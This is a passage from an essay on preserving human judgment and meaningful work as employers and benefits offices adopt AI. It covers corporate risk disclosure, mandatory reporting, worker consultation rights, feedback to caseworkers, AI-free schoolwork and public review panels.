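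These documents show what companies say in public, which may differ from what they do. A bank might train its loan officers well without mentioning it, or publish principles that nobody follows. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it addressed. The study also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded when the sample was chosen.

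Still, little here suggests that companies will deal with either danger unprompted. Saeri and colleagues want a common set of risks that all large companies must report on, with more for particular industries and for companies that build or use AI. They cite British rules that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, after which those companies cut emissions by about 8 per cent relative to similar European ones. This supports the argument that institutions can act on accountability, although emissions are easier to report than either danger because everyone measures them in tonnes. A company could report how many planted errors its reviewers catch, but there is no comparable figure for how much meaning its employees have lost.

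### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures could protect both judgment and meaning, which would make it less pressing to decide which comes first. One is to give workers a say in how their employer introduces AI. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor them. Under a 2023 agreement with Hollywood studios, American screenwriters may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to.

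Benefits officers with similar power might let the software take notes and keep talking to applicants themselves, much as the London social workers did. They would keep the work that needs judgment, which is probably also the work they value. Tasioulas offers a deeper reason for this approach: he thinks how people reach a decision matters, as well as what results from it. An officer who helped choose the software has helped shape her own work, even if her managers would have chosen the same product.

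But workers' interests can differ from those of the people they serve. Tired officers might vote to give the machine the most distressing cases and keep the easy ones, which would not help the applicant who was in hospital. So applicants, or groups that represent them, also need a say.

Another measure would be to tell the officer what happened to the people whose claims she decided. The experiments on AI advice suggest that this feedback would improve her judgment. If she heard that a payment had kept a family in its home, she would also know that her work had mattered.

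Schools can protect both judgment and meaning by having students do some demanding work without AI. Social Europe warns that people who delegate intellectual work lose the understanding that comes from doing it. A student who has struggled through a proof can more easily notice a bad one, and she has also achieved something herself.

Most of these measures help only people who have a job or are preparing for one. Someone whose employer no longer needs her gains nothing from a vote on its software. But she could serve on a public panel that reviews the claims the benefits office has refused each month and can require the office to respond. If the office had to reconsider a case whenever the panel found a mistake, other people would depend on her judgment, whether or not she was paid.
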